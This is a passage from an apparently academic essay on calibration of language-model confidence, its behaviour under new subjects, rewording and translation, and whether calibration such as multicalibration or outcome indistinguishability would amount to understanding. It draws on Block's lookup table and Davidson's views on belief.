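B's AUROC falls in the second row, where B is perfectly calibrated, because most questions are about history and B can't distinguish between history questions. It rises again in the third row, where B is miscalibrated, because the two subjects differ more in accuracy. So neither a good AUROC nor good calibration on new questions is evidence of the other.

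B's failure may have the same cause as A's. Suppose half the original history questions were about the modern world, where the model gets 60% right, and half were about the ancient world, where it gets 20%. If all the new questions are about the ancient world, accuracy on history falls to 20% even though the model is as good at each period as before. A forecaster who separated ancient from modern history would have stayed calibrated. Sorting questions more finely protects against more kinds of shift, but not against a change in accuracy within the finest groups.

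B's forecasts average 52.5% in both the second and third rows, so we can detect the drop in accuracy to 37.5% only by marking the answers. Calibration depends on both the system and the set of cases, so an ECE measured on exam questions describes the system's calibration only on those questions.

### New subjects and new tasks

When the questions or their wording change, trained confidence scores often still rank answers well but stop matching how often the answers are correct. This happened when Xiao and colleagues moved their correctness predictor from exam questions to trivia. An older study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), has a more extreme case. The researchers used about 20,000 marked answers from 16 sets of questions to train models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

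The training carried over to some new material. The training data included almost no social science, but the confidence scores worked about as well on that subject as on others. Models that had learned to judge multiple-choice answers could also judge open-ended ones, and they gave lower confidence to questions that have no known answer.

Computer programming differed more from the training material, which included none. Kapoor and colleagues tested three models on 62 easy programming problems and compared each trained judge with the same model before training.

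| Model | Programs correct | ECE: before | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Ranking improved in all three, but calibration improved in only one. LLaMA wrote only two correct programs, too few for a reliable AUROC, so its ECE is more informative. With 3.2% accuracy, an ECE of 0.464 requires an average confidence of at least 43%. The judge had learned the success rates typical of ordinary questions and had no information that this model could hardly program.

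Kapoor and colleagues use a comparison to explain what such a judge may have learned. Alice dabbles in many languages, and a friend who speaks only English keeps a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each. Without understanding a word, the friend can recognise a language by its sound and look up how likely Alice is to make a mistake. But the spreadsheet will be wrong if Alice takes lessons, and it has no entry for a language she has never tried.

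In one experiment, researchers replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so a judge could learn only which questions the model tends to get right. This judge did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe on hidden states, but much worse than a judge trained on the real answers. Judges trained on the real answers had therefore also learned something about how answers fit questions.

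Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, ran a more thorough test on programming with two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each program with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers tried to predict whether each program would pass its tests and whether the model's verdict was right. They fitted linear probes on programs in one language and tested them on another, using Python, C++ and Java. They also tested probes fitted on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition puzzles, on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

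| Predicting | Token probability: same language | Token probability: new language | Probe: same language | Probe: new language | Practical tasks: probe fitted on them | Practical tasks: probe fitted on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's programs | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| gpt-oss's programs | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| Qwen's verdicts | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.639 | 0.480 |
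| gpt-oss's verdicts | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.507 | 0.478 |

The comparison almost guarantees that token probabilities will appear to lose no accuracy when the language changes. Their only fitted parameter is a temperature setting, so both columns average almost the same scores on the same programs. The probes did lose accuracy, which removed most of their advantage over token probabilities for Qwen's programs and all of it for gpt-oss's. A probe for verdicts did slightly worse than guessing when it was moved from puzzles to practical tasks.

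The probes for programs held up better between the two sets of problems, probably because they mostly recognise hard problems, much as forecaster B sorts questions by type. Campos and colleagues found that after a change of language, the methods had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 when comparing programs for the same problem. They also found that in the original language, a probe on Qwen's hidden state before it had written any code did as well as a probe on its state after it had read the finished program.

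The study measures ranking, not calibration, but its pass rates suggest how a change of task would affect calibration. In one of its test sets, 80.4% of gpt-oss's puzzle solutions passed, compared with 45.8% of its programs for practical tasks. A forecaster who expected the practical programs to pass as often as the puzzle solutions would overestimate their pass rate by about 35 percentage points.

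One method was more robust, but only on one model. Campos and colleagues searched for a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They copied part of the hidden state from the run on one program into the run on another, and adjusted which part they copied until the second verdict matched the first. A probe limited to this part, which was six numbers, had an AUROC of 0.728 on Qwen's verdicts in a new language, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe. For gpt-oss, it did slightly worse than the ordinary probe. The Qwen result fits the idea that information a model uses carries over better than information that is merely present, but conflicting results from two models can't establish it.

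Other tests from 2026 found that better training reduces the damage but does not remove it. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on science and trivia questions. Their ECE was lower than the best rival method's, but still clearly above zero. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) transferred confidence scores between groups of languages. Raw token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.14, and a method based on agreement between answers had 0.08. A variant that used token probabilities to estimate this agreement was well calibrated on familiar problems, but it was worse calibrated than the raw probabilities when transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), a Llama model trained on easy school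 science stayed well calibrated on harder science and common-sense questions, though this is a much smaller change than going from trivia to programming.

### Typos, Yoda and translation

A change of subject can make a question harder, so a drop in performance may have nothing to do with how the system handles meaning. Rewording is a more direct test because the facts stay the same. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements and question-answer pairs from four datasets. They added one to five typos, scattered punctuation through the text, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), and machine-translated the text into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which, unlike the other changes, reverses whether a statement is true.

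They then measured how well three methods separated true statements from false ones in ten models. The methods were a linear probe and a small neural network probe, both on the hidden states, and P(True).

Earlier studies fitted a probe on ordinary text and tested it on different text. If that probe fails, the model may still separate true from false in a way that probe doesn't detect. Haller and colleagues therefore fitted new probes on each altered version of the text. If even a new probe does badly, the hidden states must separate true and false less clearly, at least in a form the probe can learn.

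To measure how unfamiliar a text was to a model, the researchers used perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average logarithmic loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. For one family of models whose training data is public, the researchers checked that versions of a text with higher perplexity also contained word sequences that were rarer in that data.

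On simple true and false statements in their original wording, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell faster for P(True) (slope −0.64) than for the two probes (−0.43 and −0.46). The next table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe on several models.

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (school science) | MMLU (exams) |
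|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

Haller and colleagues describe these slopes as standardised, but a slope between two fully standardised variables can't go below −1, so they are best used only for comparison. Even in comparisons, a flat slope doesn't necessarily show robustness, because a probe whose AUROC starts near 0.5 has little room to fall. This may explain the flat slopes for the small Gemma model. The researchers left their smallest Llama model out of a comparison of sizes for the same reason, as its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original text.

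The steep slopes for the largest Llama are also ambiguous. Its hidden states contain 8,192 numbers, twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter version's, so a new probe has more weights to fit on the same number of statements. P(True), which needs no fitting, became slightly more robust with size. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original text and used the same layer for the altered versions, which may exaggerate the decline if another layer works better for odd wording.

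The decline extended to facts the model knew. Haller and colleagues separately analyzed the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form. AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell about as fast. For P(True), the slope was −0.67, compared with −0.59 on all questions. They didn't report whether the model still answered the questions correctly after the changes.

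Typos, stray punctuation and Yoda-style word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Translation into French and Spanish lowered it more, although perplexity hardly rose. The drop from translation is harder to excuse than the drop from typos, because a good French sentence is clear to anyone who reads French. But machine translation can introduce mistakes, and the models may be weaker in those languages than in English.

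Negation had no effect on the new probes, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are robust to it. But the result could be the same if the model ignored the word "not" and produced the same hidden state for "Paris is not in Japan" as for "Paris is in Japan". Every statement in the altered set is negated, so every label is reversed, and a new probe could keep the same AUROC by reversing its weights. P(True) fell noticeably on negated statements, which suggests that the model does have some trouble with them.

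The study measures only discrimination, the ability to sort true statements from false ones, and this is what declined. Even a probe fitted on badly garbled text could be calibrated, by giving nearly every statement a probability of 50%. A confidence score that nobody refits, such as the one a chatbot states in its reply, can become miscalibrated as well.

### Stated confidence under altered wording

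Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, then changed the wording of the questions. They first used a public collection of film review sentences that had been altered to cause wrong answers, but not to affect confidence. The model had to classify each sentence as positive or negative. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by at most 5%.

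Obadinma and Zhu describe this as robust confidence. For a user it is a fault, because confidence should fall when accuracy does. If a model is 90% confident and 90% accurate on the original sentences, but 86% confident and 70% accurate on the altered ones, its confidence has dropped only 4 points and is now 16 points too high.

They then searched for small wording changes that would lower the stated confidence. On medical, legal and general questions, two such searches lowered the average confidence of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 by 5.8 and 7.6 points. On the questions where a search succeeded, the drop was about 18 points. Many answers changed too, including 22% and 42% of those that had been correct. The larger GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B were affected similarly, with average drops of 4 to 7 points.

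Some of these edits could remove a word, which may change what a question asks, so not all of them count as rewordings. The search also looked for the worst case, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary user's phrasing would have this effect. But they do suggest that a model's stated confidence depends partly on features of the wording that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

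A confidence score can also be too stable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared many ways of getting confidence from language models while varying the language of prompts and answers. Most methods were well calibrated and gave stable scores, but those scores barely changed when the meaning of the answer did. Forecaster A is the extreme case, since it gives 65% for every wording and for both "Canberra" and "Sydney".

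### Close variants of easy questions

These studies used models that are now old or fairly small. Current models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions, but they are still less consistent than their accuracy suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Questions in the same family differ in names, clause order or layout, and may have different correct answers. The study put each question to each model six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed every time.

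| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all four tries | Correct on all four tries at all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Some of this drop is expected because the model has to pass all four variants. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the variants were independent, it would pass all four 0.938⁴ = 77% of the time, close to the actual 80.5%. Failing one variant is therefore only weak evidence that the model will fail the others. When one of the twelve best models failed anything in a family, the failures were usually all on one question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. A model that completely lacked the skill would be unlikely to do this.

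The failures weren't random, though. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong attempts across the other three variants combined. Something about that variant was hard for language models in general. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the writing stage, so models should fail ordinary variants less often. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, which has little to do with wording.

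In 8% of the wrong attempts, a model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition the researchers had altered. These questions change the meaning while keeping the wording familiar, which is the reverse of what typos do. A system that relied on familiar wording would have trouble with both.

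### Does fragility mean a lack of understanding?

Haller and colleagues infer from their results that models may learn shallow knowledge tied to particular phrasings. One could go further and argue that language models lack semantic understanding, because someone who understands a claim can recognise it in different words and the models often can't. If a model's internal feature for a thing disappeared after a few typos, it would fall short of even the lowest of Beckmann and Queloz's levels, which requires the feature to survive a change of description.

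People also do worse on garbled text, even when they understand the subject. A mechanic who understands engines may still replace the wrong part after misreading a smudged work order. Typos may also be a bigger obstacle for a language model than for a person, because a person sees a familiar word with two letters swapped, while the model may receive an entirely different set of tokens. A model that does worse on garbled questions could therefore have learned only to recognise familiar phrases, or it could have the knowledge but not always be able to make out the question.

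Fragility doesn't settle whether a model is calibrated either, because a model that becomes less accurate stays calibrated if its confidence falls to match. Here are three imaginary models, all 90% accurate and 90% confident on clean text.

| Model | Accuracy on garbled text | Confidence on garbled text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Stays confident | 60% | 88% | 28 points too high |
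| Loses confidence needlessly | 90% | 60% | 30 points too low |

When the questions or their wording change, the first model loses as much accuracy as the second, but its confidence also falls, which warns users that its answers are less reliable. The third model's accuracy doesn't fall, but its confidence is the least well calibrated of the three.

But adjusting confidence in this way takes no understanding. Perplexity rises on most garbled text, so a forecaster could learn to assign 90% confidence when perplexity is low and 60% when it is high. A model that could distinguish the questions it had deciphered from the rest would do better. Suppose it deciphers 50 of 100 garbled questions and gets 45 of them right, then guesses at the other 50 and gets 15 right. If it assigns 90% to the first group and 30% to the second, it is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81. A forecaster that uses only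 perplexity assigns 60% to all 100, which is also calibrated but gives an AUROC of 0.5.

An experiment could use this difference to separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask a model the same questions in their original and altered wording and record its answers and confidence. They would also give both versions to people, to check that the meaning survives and to measure how much worse they do on the altered one. If the model has the knowledge but has trouble parsing the new wording, its confidence should fall mainly on the questions it now gets wrong, even among versions with equal perplexity. Its accuracy should also recover if it first rewrites the question in plain words. If it has only learned familiar phrases, its confidence should depend on the phrasing, whether or not the answer is right, and should be highest when it gives the textbook answer to an altered riddle.

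Haller and colleagues, Obadinma and Zhu, and Kelly and colleagues each ran part of this experiment. The film-review test is closest to the full version because it compares accuracy and confidence on original and altered sentences. Its result resembles that of the second imaginary model, which is bad for calibration and somewhat supports the view that confidence follows phrasing. But the reported results are averages, so we can't tell whether confidence fell on the sentences the models got wrong. Judging the tone of a review also differs quite a bit from judging whether a claim is true.

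Kelly and colleagues tested current models on close variants of questions, but didn't ask them to state their confidence. They did record whether a model expressed doubt or offered alternatives when it was wrong. Anthropic's models did so on 39% of the questions examined, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The study didn't check correct answers for the same signs of doubt, so Anthropic's models may have hedged more when they were wrong, or may just hedge more often in general.

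## Would calibration on every kind of case amount to understanding?

A forecaster can be calibrated over a whole set of questions and still be far off on the reworded ones. One response is to require calibration separately on every group that matters, including science questions, history questions and reworded questions. Errors in one group could then no longer cancel errors in another, and perhaps only a system that understood the questions would pass.

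The proposal depends on which groups count. With a short list, forecaster B passes just by telling science from history. If every possible group counts, including the group of correct answers, only forecaster C, who is certain and always right, can pass. People who understand science are not always right about it, so a sensible test has to use more groups than the short list but not every possible group.

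### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) defined an intermediate standard in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, out of concern for fairness. Suppose a lender gives everyone in a poor community a 30% chance of repaying a loan because 30% of borrowers there repay. The forecasts are calibrated for the community, but the lender will turn away people who are very likely to repay, even if their records clearly set them apart.

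A forecaster is multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a tolerance α, inside each group. The groups may overlap. Each must contain at least a minimum share γ of all cases, and a fairly simple program must be able to tell from the available information whether a case belongs to it. The second requirement rules out groups that people can identify only afterwards, such as the borrowers who repaid.

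Their procedure starts by forecasting 50% for everyone. Within each group, it then compares each forecast with the share of positive outcomes among the members who received that forecast. Wherever the gap exceeds the tolerance, it shifts those members' forecasts by the amount of the gap. It repeats this until no such gap remains.

Suppose a model answers four equally common kinds of question. It gets 90% of science questions right in their original wording and 70% when someone rewords them. For history, the figures are 50% and 30%. The listed groups are science questions, history questions, questions in their original wording and reworded questions.

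| Correction | Answers corrected | Old forecast | New forecast | Mean squared distance from the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | | 50% | 0.0600 |
| 1 | Science | 50% | 80% | 0.0150 |
| 2 | History | 50% | 40% | 0.0100 |
| 3 | Reworded, with a forecast of 80% | 80% | 70% | 0.0075 |
| 4 | Reworded, with a forecast of 40% | 40% | 30% | 0.0050 |
| 5 | Original wording, with a forecast of 80% | 80% | 90% | 0.0025 |
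| 6 | Original wording, with a forecast of 40% | 40% | 50% | 0 |

Reworded science questions weren't on the list, but the procedure separated them anyway, because it checks each group at each level of forecast.

The last column shows why the procedure stops. Shifting some forecasts by their average error reduces the mean squared distance by the share of cases shifted times the square of that error. The first correction shifts half the cases by 0.3, which removes 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045. The distance is at most 0.25 at the start, when every forecast is 50%, and it can't fall below zero. If every correction shifts at least 1% of the cases by at least 5 percentage points, it removes at least 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

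In practice nobody knows the true rates, so the procedure has to estimate them from marked cases. The number of marked cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method needs grows roughly as

log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of examples needed. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest permitted group multiplies it by about 2.8. Running time is a bigger obstacle when there are many groups, because it grows in proportion to their number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a general shortcut for the search would also solve a learning problem that researchers believe to be hard.

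### Real and simulated outcomes

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put forecasts through a wider range of tests. They imagine a medical board that receives patients' files, each with an outcome for five-year survival. The outcomes are either real, or a computer has drawn them at random from the forecasts, so that a patient with a forecast of 70% survives in 70% of draws. The forecasts pass if no test in a chosen class can tell the difference:

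|P(test accepts a case with its real outcome) − P(test accepts a case with a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε, for every test in the class.

Suppose a test, applied to the earlier 100 science and 100 history answers, accepts a case if it is a science question with a correct answer. It accepts 90 of the 200 real cases, or 45%. With outcomes simulated from forecaster A's 65% forecast, it accepts 32.5% on average, so A fails by 12.5 points. With outcomes simulated from B's forecasts, it accepts 45% on average, so B passes.

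This standard is essentially equivalent to multicalibration when tests use only the cases, their outcomes and the forecasts for them. It is much more demanding when a test can also query the forecaster about other cases. Suppose the forecasts are for claims about how many trios or quartets of mutual friends a social network contains. Counting quartets directly is slow, but a test can query the forecaster for the number of trios among each person's friends, add up the answers and divide by four, since the sum counts each quartet once for each member. If the forecaster is right about trios, the test can therefore check its forecasts about quartets quickly. The same method works for groups of five, six and so on.

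Dwork and colleagues use chains of this kind to prove that passing a set of simple tests can take far more computation than running them. The proof relies on a standard assumption about how hard such counting is. They conclude that people who audit risk scores used in courts should at least be able to run the program on cases they choose, rather than only review scores it has already produced.

Even so, forecasts can pass every practical test without being close to the truth. Suppose each claim says that a different encrypted message begins with "yes", and half of the claims are true. If no efficient method can break the code, forecasting 50% for every claim will pass every efficient test, even though each claim is either true or false. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model can be incorrect without any efficient inspection revealing it.

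### No guarantee for each single case

Calibration within groups may not reassure a patient who wants to know about her own case. Statisticians have studied whether a method can do better for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown number. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg and wants such statements to be right 95% of the time.

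Conformal prediction makes it easy to get a guarantee that holds on average. The doctor fits any prediction rule to half of the past patients, measures its errors on the other half, and makes the interval wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors. This works even if the rule is poor, as long as new patients come from the same population as the old ones. But if 4% of patients are under 25, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and right for 99% of everyone else, and the average would still be 95%.

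Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee useful intervals that are right 95% of the time for each individual. The argument can be sketched with a patient whose exact combination of age, weight and symptoms is new to the doctor. A second world could differ from ours only in that patients almost exactly like this one see their blood pressure fall by 60 mmHg. If there are few enough such patients, the doctor's past data will almost certainly include none of them, so the data will look the same in both worlds and the method will produce the same interval. To be right 95% of the time in both, the interval must nearly always include 60 as well. The same argument works for any other number, so the interval's expected length must be infinite.

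For a claim that is either true or false, similar reasoning means that a method with this guarantee would nearly always have to give both "true" and "false" as possible answers. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, gives two exceptions, one where the statistician already knows the distribution that generates the data and one where exactly the same case has a real chance of coming up again.

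A weaker guarantee might cover every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. The doctor can get this by using intervals that are right 99.5% of the time overall, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, the intervals would be wrong for at most 5% of its members. Those intervals will usually be very wide, though, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. They suggest restricting the groups, for instance to patients who resemble the one in question, which is the same kind of compromise as multicalibration.

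### Does a single case have a true probability?

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that each case has a true probability, even if nobody can observe it. Dawid doubts this in *On Individual Risk* (2018). He considers the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer could use the death rate among people who share Sam's age, sex and smoking habits. Adding his diet and exercise changes the rate and shrinks the group, and with enough detail only Sam is left. Dawid sees no reason why the rate should settle along the way to a "deep" risk that belongs to Sam himself, and evidence would be hard to collect as the group shrinks.

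More data doesn't always help either. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of the other students failed this one. Both figures are reasonable estimates of his risk of failing, and they differ because they are based on different information.

Dawid therefore works in the other direction, from forecasts to groups. He fixes the information a forecaster may use and requires calibration on every selection of cases that someone could make with that information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Any two forecasters who meet this standard must agree more and more closely as the record grows. The information then almost determines the probabilities, but only in the long run, since a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still meet the standard. Also, no general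 method produces such forecasts.

The right forecast depends on what information is available. A's 65% is right for someone who can't see a question's subject, while B's 90% and 40% are right for someone who can. These forecasts are consistent because B's average 65%. Dawid says in a footnote that objective individual risks do not exist.

Whether calibration on every kind of case would amount to understanding depends on what counts as a kind of case. The claim that the Moon's gravity causes the tides is true, so 95% can be the right probability for it only relative to some limited body of information. "Every kind of case" must then mean every kind that the information can distinguish. A forecaster with very poor information can meet that standard, even if it only counts the words in each question.

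### Groups defined by meaning

Anyone who thinks such calibration would amount to understanding should therefore group claims by their meaning. We test people in the same way. To find out whether someone understands the claim about the tides, we rephrase it and ask what follows from it.

These questions can also be made into groups. One group could contain rewordings of claims marked true, another the negations of those claims, and a third their consequences, such as that tides would be weaker if the Moon were further away. A multicalibrated forecaster must give probabilities near 100% to the rewordings and consequences, which are all true, and near 0% to the negations, which are all false. A forecaster that gave true claims 90% in familiar wording and 50% in unfamiliar wording would fail. One that succeeded on thousands of such groups would respond to what sentences mean, however they were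 worded, and we have little other evidence when we judge that another person understands something.

One objection is that the correcting procedure understands none of this. It needs only marked outcomes and a program that identifies each group. In the sequential game, where feedback follows every case, even a forecaster who knows nothing can pass a list of such tests.

The objection is right that the correcting procedure contributes no understanding, but the forecaster may still have some, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues build it out of the programs that recognise the groups. A program that could recognise every rewording of a claim, and everything that follows from it, would already do much of what we call understanding the claim. Any sensitivity to meaning in the forecaster came from whoever supplied those programs, since the corrections only adjust its probabilities.

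Groups of claims that weren't used in fitting are a better test of understanding. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee calibration on them, but understanding why the Moon causes tides should carry over to new claims about tides. When researchers have tested confidence scores on new subjects and new wording, the scores have often carried over poorly.

### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the best-known argument that no such test could be enough. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's replies are sensible. They might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at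 random and types the next line. After the judge's next sentence, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant but aren't evidence of the player's skill. Block still accepts that a machine with its own means of learning and solving problems could be intelligent.

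A similar table could list every claim of up to 20 words, along with the probability a well-informed team gave it. If the team did its work well, the table would be calibrated on rewordings, negations and consequences, and it would answer follow-up questions correctly. The team could extend the table for a longer test. Even a test with access to the table's code might not detect that the answers came from a table, because the tests in outcome indistinguishability compare real outcomes with simulated ones, regardless of how a forecaster arrived at its numbers.

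Ben-Yami disputes part of this in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. For instance, a judge might ask it about today's news. Block answers that an intelligent person can be out of touch, as Robinson Crusoe was. The judge could also tell the machine the news first, since the list includes conversations in which that happens.

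### Does it matter that the table is impossibly large?

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts a table for 100-word conversations at 10^400 entries. Nobody could build a table of either size, so any real system that passes must work in some other way.

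In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how critics of a related argument, John Searle's Chinese Room, have used this point. They say we could explain how a compact program held a convincing conversation only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, since it implies that a difference in size could mean one program has a mind and another doesn't, even if both give exactly the same answers.

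Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That seems right. If the table understands nothing, then passing a finite set of tests doesn't logically guarantee understanding, however well someone chooses the tests. But his reply doesn't settle what we should infer about a real machine that passes the tests and is far too small to contain the table.

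Small size is weaker evidence of understanding in a calibrated forecaster than in a program that can hold a conversation. Forecaster A consists of a single number. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, however complicated the truth is, there is a multicalibrated forecaster not much larger than the programs that recognise the groups. A forecaster can be both small and calibrated because it can give middling probabilities wherever it can't tell true from false, but someone who tries this in conversation will soon sound evasive.

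The size argument therefore applies only to a forecaster that also discriminates well over an enormous range of claims. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a measure that fits this idea. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of its description in bits. A table with 1,000 entries of 10 bits each scores 9.97 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.001, and larger tables score less. A rock scores zero, and so would forecaster A, which gives every question the same answer. A high score requires a short description that produces many different outputs, much like the compact rules that replace memorised facts at the highest of Beckmann and Queloz's levels.

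A language model with 70 billion parameters can assign a probability to any of those 10^80 strings, so it can't be a table of them. It could still be a mixture of memorised facts, shallow rules and hedging. To tell that apart from understanding, a tester would have to check that, on claims the model is unlikely to have memorised, it gives high probabilities to the true ones and low ones to the false, instead of 50% to both.

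## Does calibration require a concept of truth or a grasp of meaning?

The tests so far use a system's forecasts to judge whether it understands. Some philosophers instead argue that nothing can be confident of a claim, or even make one, without a concept of truth or a grasp of meaning. If they are right, a system that understands nothing can't really be calibrated about truth, however well its probabilities match outcomes.

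### Does confidence require a concept of truth?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that only creatures with language can have beliefs. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes two of his premises: hopes, fears and similar attitudes require a background of beliefs, and having a belief requires having the concept of belief. Davidson was thinking about animals, but his view suggests an argument about calibration:

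1. A system that is calibrated about whether claims are true has degrees of confidence in them.
2. Confidence in a claim is a degree of belief.
3. Nothing can have beliefs without the concept of belief.
4. Anything with the concept of belief grasps that a belief can be true or false.

Therefore a calibrated system has a concept of truth.

The step from having beliefs to having the concept of belief is doubtful. The philosopher Adina Roskies examines it in *Davidson's Master Argument* by asking how much the concept includes. Psychologists often set a demanding standard for having the concept, which is passing the false-belief test. A child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, sees another person move the toy, and has to say where the first person will look for it. Most children fail until they are about four. Yet a three-year-old who says the ball is under the bed surely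 believes it, so belief can't require a concept that demanding. Some researchers think infants have this concept well before they can speak. If so, Davidson would be wrong for a different reason, because he held that the concept requires language.

The least demanding standard for having the concept of truth is grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Davidson treated surprise as a sign of this, because someone who is surprised has noticed that a belief was wrong. But infants who can't speak also seem to be surprised. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind it. When she lowered the screen, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys react to unexpected outcomes in similar ways. Roskies concludes that this weak concept of truth doesn't require language.

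It may not require much else either. In Roskies's account, the infant compares an expectation with what it sees and gives priority to what it sees. Similarly, the hedging forecaster keeps a running total of how far each forecast has been from the outcomes, and always corrects its forecasts to fit the outcomes. If comparing and correcting were enough for a concept of truth, a few lines of arithmetic would amount to one. It is more plausible that they aren't enough, since the infant reacts to a missing toy, while the forecaster would do the same sums whatever the numbers stood for.

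Language models do well on the demanding standard, but it is less clear that they meet the weak one. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which models match people on written tests of reasoning about other minds. But once training ends and people start using a model, wrong predictions no longer change the network. The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state that can't change in response to strong counter-evidence isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that a model can still revise its answers within a conversation when the prompt contains new information. The model loses these revisions when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they have learned.

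### Barometers and hesitant animals

Davidson's argument fails for a simpler reason if a calibrated system doesn't need beliefs. Suppose a barometer's owner records its reading each day. Rain followed on 80 of the 100 days when the pointer was low and on 20 of the 100 days when it was high. She paints "80%" at the low end of the dial and "20%" at the high end. As long as the climate stays the same, the barometer gives calibrated forecasts of rain, with an AUROC of 0.80, even though it has no beliefs or concepts.

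Davidson could answer that the owner makes the forecasts and the barometer only moves a pointer. He may be right about who makes the claim, but calibration is a match between numbers and outcomes, and the barometer's numbers do match the outcomes.

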